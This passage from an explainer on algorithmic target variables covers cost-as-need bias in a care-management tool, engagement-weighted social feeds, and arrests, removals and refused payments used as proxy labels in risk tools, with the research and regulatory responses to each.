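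Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst interviewed by Fierce Healthcare, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She said good practice often means using several kinds of information to choose patients for care management. When it is unclear who is at fault, a poor target can escape review. A developer can say it sold a cost predictor, and a hospital can say it bought a measure of risk, so neither may feel responsible for checking whether cost is a good measure of need.

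### The manufacturer and the regulators

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The two teams then kept the tool's sample, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

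(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 ≈ 84%

This is strong evidence that changing the label can remove much of the measured bias without any new statistical method, but it is weaker evidence about medical need as a whole. The study measured bias using chronic conditions, and the new label included a health measure, so some of the improvement may reflect training on something close to the measure used to judge it. The 84% figure was also calculated on existing data. At the time of publication, the researchers still hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the tool.

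New York's financial services and health departments responded quickly, writing to UnitedHealth's chief executive about the tool on 25 October 2019. The journal article had not named the tool, but the departments identified it as Impact Pro. Government Technology reports that they told the company to show that the tool was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They objected to "relying on historic spending to triage and diagnose current patients".

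In December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health care companies. They asked the companies for details of their algorithms and safeguards against bias (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). All this pressure came after publication, when the tool was already in wide use.

### Whether care-management tools still predict cost

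In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms from the study "remain in use today" and that many developers describe cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He named no products and gave no figures. He said the problem also affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who has trouble getting care.

The Johns Hopkins ACG System is a long-established and widely used commercial tool. Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who belong to the group that maintains it, report that its models predict expected costs, hospitalisation and readmission. In *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, they used data on 350,463 patients to compare methods for predicting who would be hospitalised and who would be in the top 5% for cost. The best method for predicting cost had an AU-ROC of 0.891,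 barely above the 0.886 of ordinary logistic regression.

Kitchen and colleagues treat both outcomes as general indicators of clinical risk and leave fairness to later work. Nearly half of their patients had no recorded race or ethnicity, which would make it hard to repeat the comparison that exposed the problem in 2019. Others still measure success by cost. In October 2025, Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* reported that AI models had identified 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for traditional methods.

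Other health systems have used hospital visits as the target. At UCLA Health, a model predicted hospital admissions and emergency visits, and care managers contacted the patients at highest risk. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) reports a 27% drop in potentially preventable admissions among 3,007 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%. Preventable emergency visits did not clearly fall.

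In December 2024, UCLA introduced a model that predicts costs for its patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older people. Each month the model identifies the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. Staff contact a random half and put the others on a waiting list for ten months, according to UCLA Health's *Evaluation of MA Proactive Care Program Using Cost Prediction Model*. Testing whether the programme helps these patients is closer to the real goal than testing predictive accuracy. But the trial cannot show whether patients chosen by another target would have benefited more, because it includes only patients with high predicted costs.

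Hospital use is also an imperfect substitute for need, since it too depends on access to care. A team at UC Davis Health spent two years developing a nine-step process for reducing bias and applied it to a model that predicts hospital and emergency visits. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) write that the outcome was "predetermined" because the health system needed to reduce such visits. The team examined how the outcomes differed by race, sex and neighbourhood, but the general choice of target was not open to change. When the team checked calibration, it found that predicted probabilities of hospitalisation were significantly lower for African American and Hispanic patients than for White patients.

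A health system that has only cost labels can still reduce the harm by changing the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the 2019 data. One used every available input, and the other left out past spending and demographics. The smaller model enrolled more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tested. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so removing it makes the model rely more on signs of illness.

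### Facts available before training

Researchers could compare patients with the same risk score, and observe how doctors responded to it, only after the score existed. But Black patients were already known to receive less health spending than White patients with the same needs, which explains those results. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known this for at least two decades, and they cite a chapter from 1997.

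The developer could also have looked for the gap in its own records. Insurance claims contain both diagnoses and costs, so anyone who also knew patients' race could have compared spending on equally ill Black and White patients without training a model. The developer compared the two groups when it repeated the study in 2019. Obermeyer and colleagues do not report whether it had data on race when it built the tool, or whether anyone there had made the comparison earlier.

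The comparison would not have required a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that distinguished among the same three labels using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The three-label experiment used only historical records, so a team could have run a similar one before deciding which model to build.

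A reviewer would have seen the shortfall in spending on Black patients only by comparing them with White patients who were equally ill. The tool did well on the industry's benchmark, which was accuracy in predicting cost. Average spending by race would also have been misleading. Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker on average.

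## Engagement as a stand-in for satisfaction

The care-management tool predicted only total cost, whereas social media companies build their targets from many quantities. Their models predict likes, replies, seconds of viewing and other recorded behaviour, known collectively as engagement, and their software combines the predictions into one score for each post. Their servers don't record satisfaction, meaning whether users think their time was well spent, although that is closer to what users care about.

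### How a ranking score works

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter), the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A model estimates the probability that this person will take each of several possible actions on each post. The software multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(not interested) + …

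In the documentation published with its code, X (2026) describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The method is common. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that Twitter's formula combined ten types of engagement in April 2023, and that TikTok reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments.

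In the earlier notation, the recorded actions are U and the weights are the rule g. The target variable is the weighted total of the person's actions, and the score predicts that total. Developers can use the logs to test each probability against what people did next, but not to determine what the weights should be.

Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts. The example below uses invented probabilities and X's weights from August 2026, which were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested". The first two weights come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, and the third comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on each new version by Mick, a user.

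| | Holiday photo | Political complaint |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 20% | 5% |
| P(reply) | 1% | 3% |
| P(not interested) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score if a reply has weight 5 | 0.107 | 0.089 |
| Score if a reply has weight 20 | 0.257 | 0.539 |

With a reply weight of 5, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.107 and ranks above the complaint. With a weight of 20, the complaint ranks well above the photo, although the reader is only a quarter as likely to like it and twice as likely to dismiss it. X uses a basic weight of 5 and raises it to 20 when the post is an original and its author and the reader follow each other.

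The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one reader will take each action, not counts of past actions. A report to moderators has a weight of −234, which some users misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have much effect. A one-in-100,000 chance of a report lowers the score by 0.0023, about as much as a half-percent chance of a like raises it.

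X also adjusts the score after adding it up. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75 and lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts. These adjustments affect what people see, so anyone auditing the target would need to examine them too.

### X's changing weights

X can change a weight in a configuration file without retraining its model, whereas a hospital that wants to predict illness instead of cost has to retrain. After Twitter, as X was then called, first published its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms adjust their weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release.

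CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported from a document in that release that a like counted as much as half a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets, so a reply counted as much as 54 likes. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. By then a reply had ten times the weight of a like.

Mick has tracked the weight on "not interested" since then. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. An auditor who checked only the "not interested" weight would wrongly conclude that X had become less willing to show people things they don't want.

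Some changes correct flaws in the target. Once a reply counts as much as many likes, people have a reason to post just to get replies. According to Mick, X now labels such posts, and its code describes a rule that excludes predicted replies from their scores. Mick could not confirm that the rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

X publishes its code in dated versions, so outsiders can see when the target changed and by how much. They can't tell from the weights alone whether X had any evidence about users' satisfaction when it changed them.

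### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube has never published its weights but has described its targets publicly for more than a decade. An employee quoted by Social Media Today said that in 2011 the company optimised for clicks and views, which may have encouraged sensational titles and thumbnails. A person looking for Wimbledon highlights might have clicked on several videos of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding any tennis, and each click would have counted as a success.

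In 2012 YouTube started to favour videos that kept people watching. It explained the change to video makers in a blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier," the post says. It also mentions more opportunities to earn revenue.

The post contains much of what belongs in a target record: a goal, a target, a rejected alternative and the reasons for rejecting it. Its evidence is weaker, because the immediate rise in viewing time that YouTube reported after the change is what should happen when a company starts optimising for viewing time. The post offers no independent evidence that viewers were happier and does not discuss people who watch for longer than they would like.

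Watch time then became a target for the company as well as its software. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in 2013 YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Anyone who questioned the proxy during those years was also questioning the company's main measure of success.

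A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In a 2021 post on the YouTube blog, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the system, wrote that the earlier switch to watch time had cut views by 20% at once, and that the company accepted this because it expected viewers to get more value. But watch time was also a flawed measure, because Goodrow had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving at cooking.

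YouTube tries to account for satisfaction by measuring "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching only if they give it four or five. Few viewers answer, so the company trained a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given, an approach Guerdan and colleagues call bridging. YouTube tests the model on survey answers that it kept out of training, but this test can't show whether people who ignore surveys feel differently about what they watch.

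YouTube does not treat satisfaction as its only goal either. Goodrow noted that the company wouldn't want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if someone might be very satisfied with it. For such topics, YouTube trains separate models on the judgments of human evaluators, whose predictions can overrule the other signals. YouTube now says the system has two goals, helping people find videos they want to watch and "long-term viewer satisfaction". Without the weights, outsiders cannot tell how much predicted survey answers count compared with watch time.

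### Facebook's points for reactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He argued that such interactions were better for people's wellbeing than passively watching videos, and expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

The details became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal reported that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30, adjusted for how close the two people were. The documents also show that staff worried because people had been commenting and sharing less, so the new target served the business as well as its users.

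Long comments can be congratulations or furious arguments, and the points system did not distinguish them well. Emoji reactions had the same problem. The Washington Post reported, based on the documents, that Facebook had weighted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, at five times a like since 2017. An employee warned early on that this might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The company reduced the weight on anger in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. The employee's written warning had been correct, but it did not lead Facebook to change the target for years.

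### What Twitter users said about their own timelines

The most direct evidence that engagement and satisfaction diverge comes from an audit by Milli and colleagues. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them during the collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

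Each figure below compares the algorithm's choices with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
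| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. Yet participants in the audit liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall, and liked its political choices less. This suggests that gains in engagement are a poor guide to gains in satisfaction, and that for political tweets engagement can rise while satisfaction falls. The audit does not support the stronger claim that ranking by engagement gives people a worse feed in general.

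The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and comparing two timelines from the same person largely separates the algorithm's effect from the person's choice of whom to follow. But participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey, and they rated tweets one at a time, which people don't do when scrolling. The audit also measured immediate reactions, so it doesn't show how people would feel about a month of either timeline.

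Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty already collected, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. Much of the reduction came from dropping tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A company that made stated preferences its target might therefore please its users but show them fewer opposing views. The researchers caution that they had few tweets to choose from, and that the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them.

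Later work on X suggests something similar. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 users about their personal values and compared their "For You" feeds with posts from accounts they followed. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement feed's order.

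Some of what people want may not fit into a weighted sum. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a news feed as a whole, considering its balance and diversity. A formula that scores each post separately can't represent a wish for balance, although a later step can add some variety, as it does on X.

### Why people engage with things they don't value

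Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan offer a theoretical explanation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a user who decides in two ways. "System 1" acts on impulse, and "system 2" considers whether the activity is worth the time. The model's platform wants to give users what system 2 values, but it observes only their behaviour.

A simplified version with invented numbers captures the main idea. A session starts with n good posts, each worth 3 units to the user and costing 1 unit of time. Later posts are worth nothing but still cost 1. System 2 would like to stop when the good posts run out, but each time the user could stop, system 1 keeps the user scrolling with probability p. On average this adds p / (1 − p) posts:

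posts viewed = n + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = 2n − p / (1 − p)

| Good posts (n) | Pull of system 1 (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 16 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

Starting from 10 good posts and a pull of 0.50, the platform can raise engagement by finding better posts or by making the feed harder to leave. Both changes increase the number of posts viewed, but only better posts increase the benefit. A platform that judges its feed by views would prefer the one that is harder to leave.

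When the net benefit falls below zero, system 2 decides not to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use their full model to show that engagement can therefore climb steadily until the user abruptly quits. So engagement can be getting worse as a target even during a long rise.

The model shows that this can happen to a well-meaning company, but not how often it does. Greed is therefore not the only possible cause of a bad feed. Replacing the managers would not help if the new ones had only the same behavioural data.

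### Buttons, surveys and return visits

One approach is to find a signal that more directly reflects what users value and use it to interpret the others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable and apply this idea to millions of Twitter users. They use explicit feedback, such as pressing a button to see less of something, as an "anchor" for the other signals.

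In its basic form, the method needs two assumptions. Let V = 1 if the user values a post and 0 if not, let A = 1 if the user presses the button, and let B stand for everything else the user does, such as liking or replying. The first assumption is that people never press the button on posts they value. The second is that they press it on a fixed share c of the posts they don't value, whatever else they do. Then:

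P(A = 1 | B) = c × P(V = 0 | B)

Suppose people press the button on 1% of the posts they don't value. If they press it on 0.2% of posts after one pattern of behaviour, they didn't value 20% of those posts. If they press it on 0.8% after another pattern, they didn't value 80%. The company can therefore learn what each pattern implies about value without guessing a weight for it. To rank posts, it doesn't need to know the 1% rate, because dividing every post's figure by the same number doesn't change the order.

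The assumptions can fail. If people are more likely to press the button on political posts they don't value than on dull ones, the method will overstate how many political posts they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt therefore treat the result as a measurement whose validity needs checking. They want designers to say what they mean by "value" before measuring it, which would put the definition in writing before anyone chooses weights.

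The usual objection to explicit feedback is that there is too little of it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that platforms rarely observe stated preferences and that engagement therefore remains the main target for ranking. People who answer surveys may also differ from other users, and some will answer as the person they would like to be. Developers of chatbots trained on user ratings have found that approval can mislead in other ways too.

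How a company asks users about their preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who were interviewed about their preferences chose the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. People who specified their preferences through a structured manual process showed no clear preference for the resulting feed, choosing it 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time. A weak response to a settings page is therefore poor evidence that users are happy with their current feed.

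Defenders of engagement can also argue that people eventually leave a service they dislike, so a company that wants them to return has a reason to satisfy them. A YouTube employee told Social Media Today that the company maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back". Goodrow reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that is right, quality and engagement can rise together over periods longer than a single session.

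Return visits are probably a better proxy than scrolling, since opening an app involves more of a decision than staying in it. But they show only whether people expect some benefit. In the example above, the user would return after a session worth 19 or one worth 11, so a platform could cut the benefit by almost half without losing anyone. Return visits also take days to observe, and the platform can't easily trace them to particular posts.

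### What employees had written

The Markup's *We’re basically pushers* (2026) describes cases in California's state and federal courts that have made internal company documents public, adding to what the companies had said themselves. One federal filing runs to 5,807 pages and includes reports by four experts who examined internal material from Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Katzenberger in the same article.

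In the YouTube documents, some of the company's doubts date from 2018 and 2019. Creator Handbook reports that a 2018 presentation described excessive viewing in terms related to addiction. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026), strategy papers from a 2019 staff meeting included an acknowledgment that driving daily use was incompatible with digital wellbeing. This is the wording of a group campaigning against the company, so it is weaker evidence than the papers themselves.

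In one exchange, employees debating product decisions discussed "viewer addiction". A YouTube executive accepted that the messages were real but said they concerned a separate app for making videos, as Creator Handbook also reports. If that is correct, the messages are weak evidence of the recommendation system's target.

Google told Newswav that the published excerpts were "cherry-picked" and a decade old, and that they prove its teams look for problems in advance. Goodrow defended watch time as a measure of user value while testifying in February 2026. According to Channels TV (2026), Goodrow told the jury that YouTube would regard relentless scrolling as a failure, because people want to quickly find something to watch. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed to internal documents citing outside research on the harm of watching too long.

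Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and a few pages from a large company don't establish what most of its staff believed. For YouTube, the public record is stronger evidence about timing. The company equated more viewing with happier viewers in 2012, and it says it had changed its algorithm to give more weight to satisfaction by 2016, so surveys were a correction to a system already in use.

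## Arrests, investigations and other official decisions as targets

Courts, child protection agencies and benefit offices often have to work with records of what officials did, such as whom the police arrested, which children a judge removed from home and which payments a caseworker refused. A model trained on these records learns to predict the officials' behaviour as well as the behaviour they were responding to.

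### Missing outcomes and altered outcomes

A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial wants to know whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. Past records show this outcome only for defendants whom earlier judges released. The others were in jail and had little chance to reoffend, so they have no label. This is the selective labels problem, in which an institution's decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed.

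In other cases everyone has a label, but the institution's own action has changed it, as a job course changes the later earnings of people who take it. Researchers call these changes intervention effects. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses an example from 1995, when a team at Carnegie Mellon University was building models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. One program learned from the records that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors explained that they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive.

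In the invented figures below, Y(0) is the outcome with ordinary care, and Y is the outcome in the records.

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 with ordinary care, Y(0) | 15 | 10 |
| Care they received | Intensive | Ordinary |
| Deaths per 100 in the records, Y | 5 | 10 |

The hospital counted every death correctly, yet a model that reproduced these labels perfectly would give patients with asthma the lowest priority for a bed. Tal argues that such mismatches are common because decision makers usually want to know what would happen under a different decision. Doctors want to compare patients as if all would get the same care. More careful labelling doesn't help with this, because labels can record only what happened under the care each patient got. Tal wants developers to measure accuracy against the outcome decision makers have in mind, but nobody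 observes that outcome, so any such measurement depends on assumptions about how past decisions were made.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues set out these assumptions in a causal diagram. It adds two variables to X, Y and Y*. D is the past decision, and Z is information that the decision maker had but the dataset lacks, such as what a caller said on the phone. Arrows run from X and Z to D, and from D to both Y and Y* if the decision can affect the outcome. The diagram gives five ways for a label to mislead:

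- Measurement error: Y differs systematically from Y*.
- Intervention effects: D changes Y and Y*.
- Selective labels: the records contain Y only for some decisions.
- Selection bias: X or Z influenced D, so some groups have too many or too few labels.
- Confounding: Z influenced both D and the outcome.

When the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of food, only measurement error can arise. Confounding is especially hard to correct. Suppose judges tend to release defendants whose families come to court, and family support also makes reoffending less likely. Released defendants would then pose less risk than detained defendants who look identical in the data, and no adjustment for the recorded variables would remove the difference.

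The framework also helps a team specify which outcome it needs. An agency that offers help, such as tutoring, needs to know what would happen without it, while one that grants an opportunity, such as bail or a loan, needs to know what would happen if it said yes. The team can record the outcome it needs before training. It can also use the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, in which the team imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what concerns would remain.

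### Re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending

COMPAS treats re-arrest as reoffending, so its labels depend on how often crimes lead to arrests. Researchers had regarded arrests for violent crime as the least biased measure of offending available, partly because the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims report in surveys. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this view on police records from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. It used about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

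| Crime | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders reflects where the crimes took place. In Memphis, where 89% of recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and some of the variation may come from differences in how police forces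 record crimes.

Suppose two people, one in each city, are both 40% likely to commit an assault that the police hear about. Their chances of arrest are:

Nashville: 0.40 × 0.54 ≈ 22%

Memphis: 0.40 × 0.26 ≈ 10%

A model trained on re-arrest would rate the person in Nashville as twice as dangerous. The type of crime also matters. Arrests for rape are rare, so someone likely to commit rape can look safer than someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault.

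For drug and traffic offences, the racial gap tends to reverse because police go looking for these crimes and minorities face a higher risk of arrest. COMPAS's label combines arrests for violent and non-violent offences, so it probably understates reoffending by some Black defendants and overstates it for others. Developers who adjust a model until its re-arrest results look equal across races could worsen its errors about reoffending. Police records can't fully correct the problem, since victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

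### The changing targets of Allegheny County's tool

Staff who answer child protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. Its developers wanted to predict "latent" risk, the harm a child would face if nobody intervened. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) explains that this would require data on children whom the agency had left alone for two years, and that no such data exist. The developers considered four substitutes.

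| Candidate target | What the developers did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed abuse or neglect | Rejected it | Most reports fell in a legal category with no meaningful definition of confirmed maltreatment |
| Death or near-death from maltreatment | Rejected it | Too rare to model, with 21 children in almost five years |
| A new report within two years, if staff did not investigate the first | Used it until November 2018 | A good decision not to investigate should spare the family without leading to another call |
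| Removal from home within two years, if staff did investigate | Used it in every version | Removal suggests that workers had serious concerns about the child's safety |

This is an unusually full target record. It covers the goal, the alternatives and the gap between latent and observed risk. The county also commissioned an ethics review before launch, but still used the re-report target for more than two years.

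Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* why version 2 dropped the re-report score. A high score could mean that a child was caught in a custody dispute with frequent calls about the same issue. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so the model overrepresented Black children. Call screeners often didn't think the high-scoring cases needed investigation, and a comparison with hospital injury records showed that the re-report score added nothing to the removal score. A reviewer could probably have raised the first two problems before training, because they concern how reports come about, but finding the last two required a working model.

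The remaining target is still an official decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the tool may predict the system's response rather than the underlying danger. They also had to train version 2 on only the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which staff had investigated, although the tool also scores cases that staff do not investigate.

The researchers checked the score against hospital visits, which the agency doesn't decide. After a high-risk report, a child's odds of a visit for injury were 1.73 times those of other children. The odds ratio for injuries from abuse was 1.46. As a control, the researchers used cancer, which abuse doesn't cause, and found no clear association overall. This is useful evidence that the score tracks harm, but it is weaker for some groups. The odds ratio for injury was 1.41 among Black children and 1.89 among others. Among children who were not Black, the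 odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury. That could be chance, since the cancer estimate is imprecise, or the score could partly reflect something broader, such as how often a family uses public services.

The county's descriptions of the target also vary. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says in a research summary that the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A parent or councillor who read only the web page would not learn that the model uses removal as a proxy for harm.

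### Refused payments as a proxy for fraud

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and a caseworker then approves or refuses each one. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flagged request as a correct referral if the caseworker refused to pay, and describes these requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent by a human decision maker".

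Fraud requires dishonesty, which a refusal doesn't establish. The assessment has no separate category for honest mistakes, so any inaccuracy that leads a caseworker to refuse a flagged request counts as fraud. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes the model as flagging claims that could contain "fraud and error".

Refusals may also be the training labels, but the department has not disclosed whether they are. In a transparency record published in December 2025, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, it described the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". It withheld its description of the development data under an exemption in freedom of information law. Under "alternatives considered", it discussed other fraud controls but no other targets.

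To deal with selective labels, the department sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that includes low-risk ones. It doesn't tell them which requests the model flagged. Without this sample, the department would know little about fraud among requests that the model passed. Caseworkers refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as sampled ones. But the outcome in both groups is a caseworker's decision, so the comparison can't show how many refusals were mistaken.

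The department's fairness test has a similar weakness. The department compares how often the model flags a group with how often caseworkers refuse the flagged requests, and treats agreement as a good sign. If caseworkers were too suspicious of some group and the model learned from them, both rates would be high and the test would not detect the bias.

The test can still detect a model that flags a group more often than caseworkers' decisions justify. In 2024–25 the model was 2.27 times as likely to flag non-UK nationals as UK nationals, yet caseworkers refused the two groups' flagged requests at about the same rate. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, yet caseworkers refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. The department said it would retrain the model. Retraining on the same labels might bring the model closer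 to caseworkers' decisions but wouldn't show whether those decisions were right. The choice of target may matter beyond advances, as the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) lists four more machine learning models in development and testing.

### The critique of predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that problems like these are built into "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight that were in use, well documented and especially consequential. They checked each for seven shortcomings, including a mismatch between target and construct, and found some evidence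 of that mismatch in all eight.

| System | What it is meant to assess | Evidence of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Concrete |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Concrete |
| Optum Impact Pro | Medical risk | Concrete |
| HireVue | Job performance | Partial |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of school | Partial |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Partial |
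| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Partial |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Partial |

"Concrete" means earlier research had shown the problem in that system. "Partial" means the evidence came from a closely related system or from the researchers' own analysis, often because the company had disclosed little.

Wang and colleagues expect mismatch between targets and constructs to recur because many constructs are unobservable and developers may have vague goals, several goals at once, or goals that differ from society's. For example, a police force might want to issue more speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads. Social scientists also use imperfect proxies, but mostly to study groups, where an error about one person does less damage.

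Some economists reply that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a rain forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no problem of this kind among the applications they analysed. Decisions about bail, loans and child protection can all change the outcome being predicted.

In "Against Predictive Optimization", Wang and colleagues conclude that systems which make decisions about people by predicting their future should be presumed illegitimate until their developers can justify them. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment. Their evidence supports asking these questions, but is less helpful for judging how serious the mismatch between a model's target and the decision-maker's goal usually is. They chose their eight cases for their importance, and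 they count small mismatches as well as large ones. Some details are also open to dispute. They expect arrest data to be biased against Black people, which fits drug offences better than the violent crimes that Fogliato and colleagues studied. They also list new reports of child maltreatment as one of the Allegheny tool's targets, more than four years after the county had dropped that target.

### Whether unaided judgement does better

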